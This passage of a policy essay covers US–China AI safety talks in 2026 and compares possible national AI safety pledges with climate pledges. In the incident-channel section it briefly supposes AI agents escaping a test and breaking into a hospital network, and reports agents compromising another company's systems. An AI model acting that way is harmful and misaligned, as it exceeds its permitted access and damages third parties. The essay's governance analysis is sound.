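The passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated a common text and then adjusted it. The most visible adjustment is the name for the technology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to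 use Trump's term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing agreed at most that Americans could use Trump's term.

This is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing. If they don't, an American official could argue that an accident involving an ordinary chatbot or trading program falls outside a channel for "SI incidents", while a Chinese official could argue that it is an AI incident. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) later reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but without going into what it means.

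The difference over status matters more. In Washington's version the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese version recorded only an agreement to create it. Bessent's later remarks fit the Chinese version better. On 10 November he told a dinner in New York that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

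Both governments also promised a "next" exchange, although they had only just announced the dialogue. They may have been counting that month's economic consultations, or even the Geneva talks, as the first exchange. Neither text explains this or specifies who should attend, how often the dialogue should meet or what it should produce.

### What the incident channel leaves open

The channel is the most concrete promise in the two texts, but neither defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough, or what the two governments would tell each other. Bessent narrowed this a little in November, saying that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the public statements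 still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

These details affect which incidents would count. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, that would probably count, since Chinese systems would be under attack and Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. If a Chinese company found during testing that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, both countries would be at risk, but nothing would have happened yet. If thieves copied an American model, Washington might hesitate to tell its main rival about the theft. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. There was no obvious Chinese victim, and neither text makes clear whether the US government should have reported the incident.

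Governments have reasons to keep quiet about all of these, because a warning reveals a failure and perhaps a capability. They have the strongest reason to speak up when an accident could look like an attack. Bessent described the dialogue in similar terms, as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel limited to that purpose would be worth having, but it would do little about dangers that develop inside a laboratory and never cross a border.

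Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. In their agreement of June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, but said only that the line was for use in an emergency. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The 2026 texts look unfinished by comparison, but Washington and Beijing can still define when the channel must be used, provided that it works in the meantime.

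A call may also go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. The two militaries were still working on this problem at the time of the September 2026 agreement, in which they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither text requires a government that receives an AI warning to do anything, or a government that sends one to shut down the model, share technical data or allow an inspection.

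### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Nine days earlier, according to The Straits Times, Bessent expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep humans in command of the technology. Of American officials' statements about the talks in 2026, this came closest to the subject of a national AI safety pledge. But Bessent expected only that the two sides would share methods, and his statement did not commit either government to require any tests.

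In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back AI innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. Trump had taken a similar position in September, when he agreed to the alert channel but was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead.

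According to the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This was one sentence at the end of a long list, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and online fraud. It set out a general aim and did not specify what either government should require of its developers.

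### Humans in military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced a larger result. In a CNBC interview, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved when AI takes part in military decisions, and called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report that quotes three versions of the promise:

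- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The three versions are not equivalent. If a general orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the third version is satisfied because a human launched the operation, but the drones' choices would break the first. Some warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid these too, if their software counted as SI, while the other two probably wouldn't. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not control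 it.

If Bessent's account is right, the agreement extends the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to at least the largest uses of conventional force. But the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the 2024 promise, while the Chinese account of what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen does not mention military use. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with a military agreement and may be what Bessent had in mind, but it doesn't confirm one. Chinese officials might have had no objection to the idea but not considered the conversation an agreement.

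Even a confirmed agreement might change little. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so under the weaker versions of Bessent's promise, the United States would have had to do roughly what it had told its own forces to do for years. Confirmation would still have some value, because each government could quote the agreement if the other appeared to be automating its forces.

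The claim that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI is weaker still. It comes from BigGo Finance, a website that summarises financial news. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account of Xi's remarks or in Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, and the claim fits badly with what Trump said about regulation that week. BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January, whereas Reuters expected them to decide its future in December. The "guardrails" may have been just the military promise Bessent described, which Reuters summarised as human involvement "and other safeguards".

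The promised November round of the dialogue was still due on 17 November, and there is no clear public record that it took place as a separate meeting. The governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was enough, and Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue. But the work Bessent described involves comparing ways of testing a model, which takes technical staff and more time than a short exchange between presidents allows.

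### Chip controls alongside the talks

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on advanced AI chips to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had been an important way round the existing controls, which limit what companies can ship to China. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

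The rule may have a large effect. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind.

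The negotiators seem to have kept chips out of the formal talks. Neither China's list of eight results from September nor the White House's account of the May summit mentions them. The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", which excludes the most contested technology. At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions.

Officials have not fully explained the separation, but Bessent's interview makes the American reason fairly clear. He argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which were being used in cyberattacks. On that view, chip controls are a safety measure. Putting them on the agenda would invite Beijing to ask for better chips in return for safety promises that Washington could not check. Bessent also insisted that keeping humans in military decisions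 had "nothing to do with competition", so the two countries could agree on it while competing.

The separation lets Beijing appear beside Washington as an equal without first settling a dispute it was unlikely to win. But it also means discussing shared risks with a government that is trying to slow China's AI industry. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit the most capable models was another way to preserve the American lead.

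The separation works for promises that affect neither country's progress, such as one to answer an emergency call. It would be much harder to maintain for a promise to delay a model until it passes a safety test, because the value of a delay depends on how quickly the other side can catch up, which depends partly on chips.

### Measured against November 2014

In September 2026 the two governments issued separate texts containing the same promises, whereas the single text Obama and Xi issued in 2014 set a different target for each country. Both countries are to take part in a dialogue and maintain a communication channel, and by Bessent's account both would keep humans involved in military decisions. Nobody objected to equal obligations because they are so light. Neither government had to argue about who was ahead, who had started late or who should do more.

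The 2026 agreements therefore don't test whether self-differentiation could work for AI, because neither government has announced a commitment of its own in these talks. A government could commit, for example, to having a national agency test every frontier model before release, starting on a certain date, or to requiring developers to meet a particular standard of security against theft. Without such commitments, the two sides had no targets to discuss in 2026, whereas in 2014 the Americans could press China over its targets.

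The talks more closely resemble an earlier stage of the climate diplomacy. In February 2014 the two governments agreed only to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020, and nine months later they announced targets. An exchange of methods for testing models could be a similar first step, giving officials a reason to meet and a common vocabulary. China's government seems to favour this reading. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). At the dinner where Bessent spoke, Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat who now heads the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, said more generally that she had never stopped believing in communication as a way to manage differences and, where possible, find common ground.

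Others saw little in the results. The news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), republished by ChinaTechNews.com, described Xi's visit to Washington as short on breakthroughs and "marked more by pomp than substance". The evidence so far favours the sceptics. The Geneva talks also looked like a first step, but no second round followed while Biden was in office. In February 2014 the climate negotiators already had a UN deadline for pledges, and the AI talks have no equivalent. The climate negotiators could also offer each other joint research on clean energy, whereas in AI the United States is restricting the equipment that China most wants.

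Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The plan could set a date for the dialogue or name the people who will run the channel. Reuters expected the presidents to deal with the tariff cuts and the trade truce in Miami, which would leave less time for AI. Chips may also come up, since Congress was considering stricter export controls in its annual defence bill in early December.

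## National AI safety pledges compared with climate pledges

The presidents due to meet in Miami in mid-December have no national AI safety pledges to exchange. Several writers and officials have proposed agreements that would ask governments for similar commitments, but they disagree about how much each country should decide for itself.

### Proposals for a Paris-style agreement

Most writers who compare AI with climate change do not design a pledge. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an article updated in February 2025, concludes that self-chosen targets probably brought more countries into the Paris Agreement but also allowed weak promises, and that governments may avoid criticising each other's failures for fear of drawing attention to their own. According to the article, most experts who compare the two would rather have an AI version of the Intergovernmental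 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, than a treaty. The article concludes that a broad agreement would still have some value as a sign that competing powers can cooperate, but it doesn't discuss what a country would promise.

Perlo, writing in Tech Policy Press the same month, treated the Paris Agreement as a warning. Governments needed 21 climate conferences to reach an agreement whose emission targets are not binding, and AI will develop much faster than those negotiations did. Perlo wanted the next AI summit to begin serious talks on binding, enforceable limits and to prepare draft text that governments could adopt quickly if severe risks became real.

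Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes the most explicit proposal in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She would combine the Paris Agreement's voluntary commitments and regular updates with the testing, limits and verification of nuclear diplomacy. Governments would agree on a definition of a frontier model, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, protection of model weights and independent tests of the riskiest systems. Technical bodies would keep the rules up to date, and political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored them.

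Palacio's proposal goes well beyond the Paris Agreement. A government that joined would have to include incident reporting in its pledge and could face penalties for falling short. In effect, every member would have the same obligations, with room to do more. This may suit AI better than a copy of Paris would, but the United States and China accepted Paris partly because nobody could penalise them for missing a target.

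*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report with many Chinese contributors, takes a different lesson from climate diplomacy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, which calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It recommends the IPCC's repeated scientific assessments, nuclear inspections and the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement as models. It also criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls. This complaint resembles Wen's at Copenhagen and suggests that Chinese experts would want to discuss chips in any negotiation about fairness.

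*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found several AI governance proposals that combine functions of the IPCC, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN and the UN's civil aviation body.

Others want the UN to take the lead. In *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*, Tamminen (2026) drew on the experience of climate change to argue for a convention. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That deadline is ambitious but not absurd for a statement of principles, since governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention in about fifteen months, although they then argued for 23 years over each country's obligations.

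### Three alternatives to self-chosen pledges

Researchers at MIRI, an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI, want a binding treaty with strict common limits, and their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and dangerous research, postponing superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The researchers do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon and describe stages that would lead up to it. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could leak secrets.

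A second approach would delay the hard obligations until something goes wrong. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on the two governments trusting each other. Governments can disagree about how likely a danger is and still agree on what to do if it appears. A government that thinks AI will never escape human control gives up little by signing, because it expects never to have to act. But both sides must be able to see the warning sign and interpret it the same way, and it must appear early enough to leave time to respond. Talks could at least produce a list of possible warning signs. The Center for American Progress, an American think-tank, urged US and Chinese officials to use their September 2026 meeting to share concerns about loss of control, though it expected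 no treaty.

Under a third approach, duties depend on what a model can do rather than on which country built it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this sort, most of which estimate capability from the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and governments can count chips more easily than measure danger. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of every model above a threshold and of its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

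A training-compute threshold would avoid the main defect of Annex I, because a country would take on stricter duties automatically once its developers crossed it. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The right figure also falls as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. A fixed threshold of 10²⁴ would then cover the leader's model today but not an equally capable model that a follower trained three years later.

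| Design | Who sets the duties | When they apply | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge and review | Each government | When it chooses | Governments may promise little |
| Uniform binding treaty | All parties together | At once | The leader gives up its lead |
| Treaty triggered by danger signs | All parties, in advance | When an agreed sign appears | The sign may be late or ambiguous |
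| Duties tied to capability | All parties, with technical bodies | When a model crosses a threshold | Thresholds go out of date |

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal could develop into any of these. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

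These are common goals, and Burnham has not yet said whether each country would choose its own way of reaching them. If each did, the compact would resemble the Paris Agreement, with national pledges under a shared aim. If the G20 turned the guardrails into rules, every country would have the same obligations. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, which may make the choice clearer.

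Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that either version would need the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives Britain an advantage over the French government, whose declaration appeared three weeks earlier. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta were missing, although Bessent had joined the discussion. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

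### An illustration: two pledges from existing rules

Nobody has drafted a matching pair of national AI safety pledges for the United States and China. The following illustrative pair uses only measures that each country already has or will have in January 2027.

The United States has both federal and state AI safety measures. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New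 York RAISE Act* (2026).

China's main rules are the Cyberspace Administration's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023). Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file its algorithm with the regulator. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. The World Internet Conference cites two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024 and September 2025. The framework is official guidance and addresses, among other dangers, loss of control over the technology.

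| | Illustrative US pledge | Illustrative Chinese pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Developers may give government testers access up to 30 days ahead | Companies must assess public services and file their algorithms |
| Who it covers | Large frontier developers | Companies whose public services could influence opinion |
| What becomes public | Developers' safety frameworks | Labels on AI-generated content |
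| Incidents | Reports to state authorities within 72 hours (New York) or 15 days (California) | Prompt reports to the authorities about illegal content |
| Loss of control | Each developer sets its own thresholds | National guidance names the risk |
| Legal force | Voluntary federal access, binding state laws | Binding filing rules, non-binding guidance |

An American official would probably say the Chinese pledge addresses the wrong dangers. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the regulator cares more about a chatbot's answers on politics than about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The official could add that the framework is not binding, and that a developer could train a very dangerous model and keep it for internal or military use without filing anything.

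Chinese officials could reply that the American pledge is hardly a national commitment. Developers can decline to give the federal government access to their models, and two state legislatures wrote the binding parts and could repeal them without federal approval. The Information reported that the Trump administration was also refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November. Early access also has a military use, since a government that examines a model before release learns what the model can do in a cyberattack. To Chinese officials, Washington could seem to be giving its intelligence agencies a head start and calling it a safety measure.

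Both sets of complaints are fair, but they differ from the complaints about Kyoto. If each side chose its own pledge, neither could say that the other had exempted itself or that someone had imposed unequal terms. The argument over who was doing enough would move to the review stage.

When governments wrote the detailed rules for the Paris Agreement in 2018, they forbade expert reviewers to judge whether a pledge was adequate. Journalists and campaigners could still make rough comparisons because each country's emissions were known. An AI review under the same restriction would have much less information to work with. It might confirm that China had received its filings and that Californian developers had published their frameworks, without showing whether either country's models were safe.

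The history of the 2014 announcement suggests that the governments should argue over the content of their pledges before announcing them, while each can still refuse to appear jointly. In 2014, the Americans persuaded China to publish an energy goal that it already had. For AI, Washington might ask Beijing to add tests to the filing process for whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Beijing might ask Washington to publish how its testers work and how many developers have given them access. Each government would still write its own pledge. Without additions like these, both could keep their pledges and change nothing, since every measure in them already exists.

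### Whether anyone can measure progress

A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, so governments can count emissions, add up their pledges and compare the total with a temperature goal. AI safety has no such unit, and the tests that might supply one are still poor. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which a small change to the wording of a question can alter a model's score. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can answer hard biology questions is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails them probably cannot help to make a biological weapon.

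In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A government could therefore keep a promise to test every model and still not know how much risk remained.

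One reply is that governments can measure conduct even if they cannot measure safety. They can track how many frontier models developers released, how many of those outsiders tested before release, how long the testers had and how quickly companies reported incidents. Airlines and hospitals keep similar records. Righetti also suggests designing tests whose results would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables untrained people to carry out the steps needed for a biological weapon.

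Counting the actions each country took, such as tests or filings, would show whether it had kept its AI safety pledge. But governments could not assess their collective progress, as they do in the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, because nobody could add American tests to Chinese filings and say how far the total fell short of safety.

### Total effort or the least careful developer

The atmosphere responds to total emissions, so a large cut in one country can make up for a small cut in another. Some AI dangers can't be offset this way. If a model that helps people make biological weapons becomes available to anyone, other developers' precautions with their own models give little protection.

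In the original example of countries A and B, each unit of effort by either country added 6 to A's payoff and 4 to B's, and an effort of e cost A e² and B 2e². Suppose now that only the lower of the two efforts counts. B gains 4 from each extra unit, and its marginal cost reaches 4 when e is 1, so it stops there. A made 3 units of effort in the original example, but now it also stops at 1 because any more would be wasted. A's payoff is 5 and B's is 2.

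Although this looks worse, neither country gains by cheating. If B dropped to half a unit, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5. Up to this level, each country needs only to be confident that the other will do its part, because if A expects only half a unit from B, A will do only half a unit too. Pledges and reports can supply that confidence more easily than they can persuade a country to act against its own interest.

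Going further would require A to compensate B. The two countries' combined payoff is highest when each does about 1.67 units, which would raise A's payoff to 7.2 but cut B's to 1.1. A payment of 1 from A to B would leave both better off than before. For AI, a more cautious country might compensate the other by sharing safety tools, helping with testing or allowing sales of some restricted chips.

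Some of AI's dangers and benefits also depend on total effort, or on the best effort anywhere. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to control advanced models and publishes it, everyone can use it. Countries that refuse to join an agreement may also be less of an obstacle than they seem. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing could detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. That helps with small countries but not if China stays out, since its developers are already among the world's best and its companies are trying to make their own chips.

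### The price of restraint

Climate policy costs money, but a country that cuts its emissions does not usually become easier to attack. Palacio wrote that the United States and China each believe falling behind in AI would leave them militarily, economically or politically vulnerable. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) adds that each sees the other as the problem. A government that fears falling behind may reject a deal that would make both countries safer if it thinks its rival would gain more.

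Some safety measures, though, help a developer keep its lead. Guarding model weights against theft also keeps them from competitors, and a developer loses very little by reporting a security failure quickly. Both governments have other reasons to want these measures, so they would be a sensible start but prove little about restraint.

How a delay affects a country's lead depends on the rule that imposes it. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If developers in both countries spend an extra month testing each new generation of models, the lead stays at six months. If only the Americans do so, they lose it after six generations. Now suppose both countries agree to stop at a certain level of capability until a common date. The Americans reach that level in January, the Chinese reach it in July, and both may continue the following January. The Americans then lose their whole lead,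 even though the rule treats both countries alike.

Washington is therefore more likely to accept a month of testing for each model than a shared pause. American officials would still have to believe that the Chinese tests were taking place. Even Wagman's proposal, which does not rely on trust, requires each side to have some other reason to believe that the other faces the same restraint.

### Checking promises without exposing secrets

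Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel sales, trade figures and satellite measurements. When the US government stopped publishing its emissions inventory, a university took over the work. But a foreign government cannot tell from satellite images whether a laboratory tested a model for its ability to attack power stations, and the laboratory may be right to keep that secret.

How serious this is depends on the promise:

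| Promise | What another government would need to see | What it might learn as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish safety frameworks | The documents | Nothing secret |
| Report serious incidents quickly | The reports, and evidence from victims | Security failures, perhaps new capabilities |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Where chips are and how developers use them | The size and purpose of data centres |
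| Test models before release | Results, or a tester with access | What a model can do in an attack |
| Protect model weights | A security audit | The weaknesses a thief would look for |

Promises near the top of the table are easy to check, but a country could keep them and still build something dangerous. Most of the promises that would do more to reduce risk are further down. Limits on computing power fall in the middle, which is why so many proposals use them. Chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, and Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres also need a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. But counting chips would not show whether a Chinese or American company was using them to train a new model or to serve customers, so inspectors would need some access to the company's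 records.

The World Internet Conference cites the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, as a precedent. The agency's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which facilities to offer for inspection, so the precedent is weakest for the two countries where it matters most for AI.

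Other methods would expose less. A tester from a country that both governments trusted could examine a model and report only whether the developer had carried out the agreed tests. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test report, a short code calculated from the file, on the day it finished the report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the code, but changing a single word would produce a different code. If a dispute arose a year later, the developer could show the report to an arbitrator, who could confirm that it had not changed since the fingerprint was published. The arbitrator could not tell from the fingerprint whether the tests were any good or whether the developer had tested its strongest model.

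### Keeping up with new models

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit a pledge every five years and normally report every two. A five-year AI pledge written in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be ending now, and any numbers in it would have been out of date long ago.

The researchers whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed expect AI thresholds to be revised far more often. One draft treaty would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this, while another paper suggests a revision "every couple of months". Diplomats rarely work that fast, and the climate conference at Antalya could not even agree on guidance about what pledges should contain.

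Governments don't have to negotiate every revision, however. The European Union's AI Act gives the job of updating the threshold to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A promise about procedure also stays useful longer than a numerical one. A government could have pledged in 2021 to have every frontier model tested before release, and that pledge would still be meaningful today if a technical body had kept the definition of a frontier model current.

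Each country could be required to file a short report whenever one of its developers released a frontier model, instead of reporting on a fixed schedule. The number of reports would then rise automatically as development sped up, and the limit would be the number of qualified testers. However, waiting for a release might be a mistake, because some of the greatest dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. In the Paris declaration, developers committed to having ways to shut down models during training and internal use as well.

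### Changes of government

The United States has announced two withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, and American AI policy has been no more stable. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The early-access arrangement also depends on an executive order, so the next president could end it immediately.

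State laws would survive a change of president, and the companies they cover might keep following the required procedures even if a state repealed its law. But the president does not control state laws and could not credibly promise China that they would stay in force. China's party leadership does not face the same electoral turnover, but it can change policy without public debate, and outsiders might be slower to notice.

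Short pledges would be less likely to outlast the president who made them. Obama's 2014 target ran for eleven years, through three changes of president. A two-year pledge made in January 2027 would expire at about the time the next president takes office, and the new president could renew it, change it or let it lapse without breaking a promise. Two-year pledges would suit power stations poorly because they last for forty years, but two years is a long time for AI models, which developers replace within months.

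### Changes to the design

Governments could answer most of these weaknesses by adding something to the Paris model, though each addition has a cost:

| Weakness | Change | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No measure of safety | Common reporting units | Governments may improve the figures and not the safety |
| The least careful developer sets the danger | A shared minimum | The argument over equal duties may return |
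| Restraint costs a lead | Conditional pledges | Each side must be able to check the other |
| Verification exposes secrets | Limits on computing power, and neutral testers | Some important promises remain uncheckable |
| New models outpace review | Shorter cycles and a report for each model | Testers are scarce |
| A successor can withdraw | Shorter pledges, with laws behind them | Governments must renegotiate more often |

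A shared minimum would be a short list of requirements for every national pledge. Obvious candidates would be testing whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, a deadline for reporting serious incidents, and a basic standard of security for model weights. In the Munich experiment, groups that negotiated a common minimum invested much more than groups whose members chose alone. The minimum would have to stay low enough for both governments to gain from it. A list that held Chinese developers at their current level, or made American developers wait for them to catch up, would cause the same kind of dispute as Kyoto did.

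Governments could borrow common reporting units from the Paris declaration. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. They also recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way. The United States and China could adopt the same formats without signing the declaration, much as rival countries use the same units for trade statistics. A table of tests and incidents would give both sides the same facts to argue over, though it would not settle which was doing more.

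Conditional pledges would address each country's fear of stopping alone. The United States might promise that its developers would hold back models above a certain capability for 30 days of government testing, provided that China did the same, and China could make the same promise on condition that the United States kept its own. This resembles the mutually conditional climate commitments that Heitzig and colleagues proposed. The condition would be worthless if neither country could tell whether the other had met it, so the first conditional pledges would have to cover things that outsiders can observe, such as the date of a public release.

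Shorter review cycles would make conditional pledges safer to offer. Under a five-year cycle, a government that kept its promise might hold back for years before a review revealed that its rival was cheating. With a review every six months, it would risk about six months of restraint, as long as the review could detect the cheating. Both governments could then begin with a promise that required them to give up little and extend it once they had seen a few review reports.
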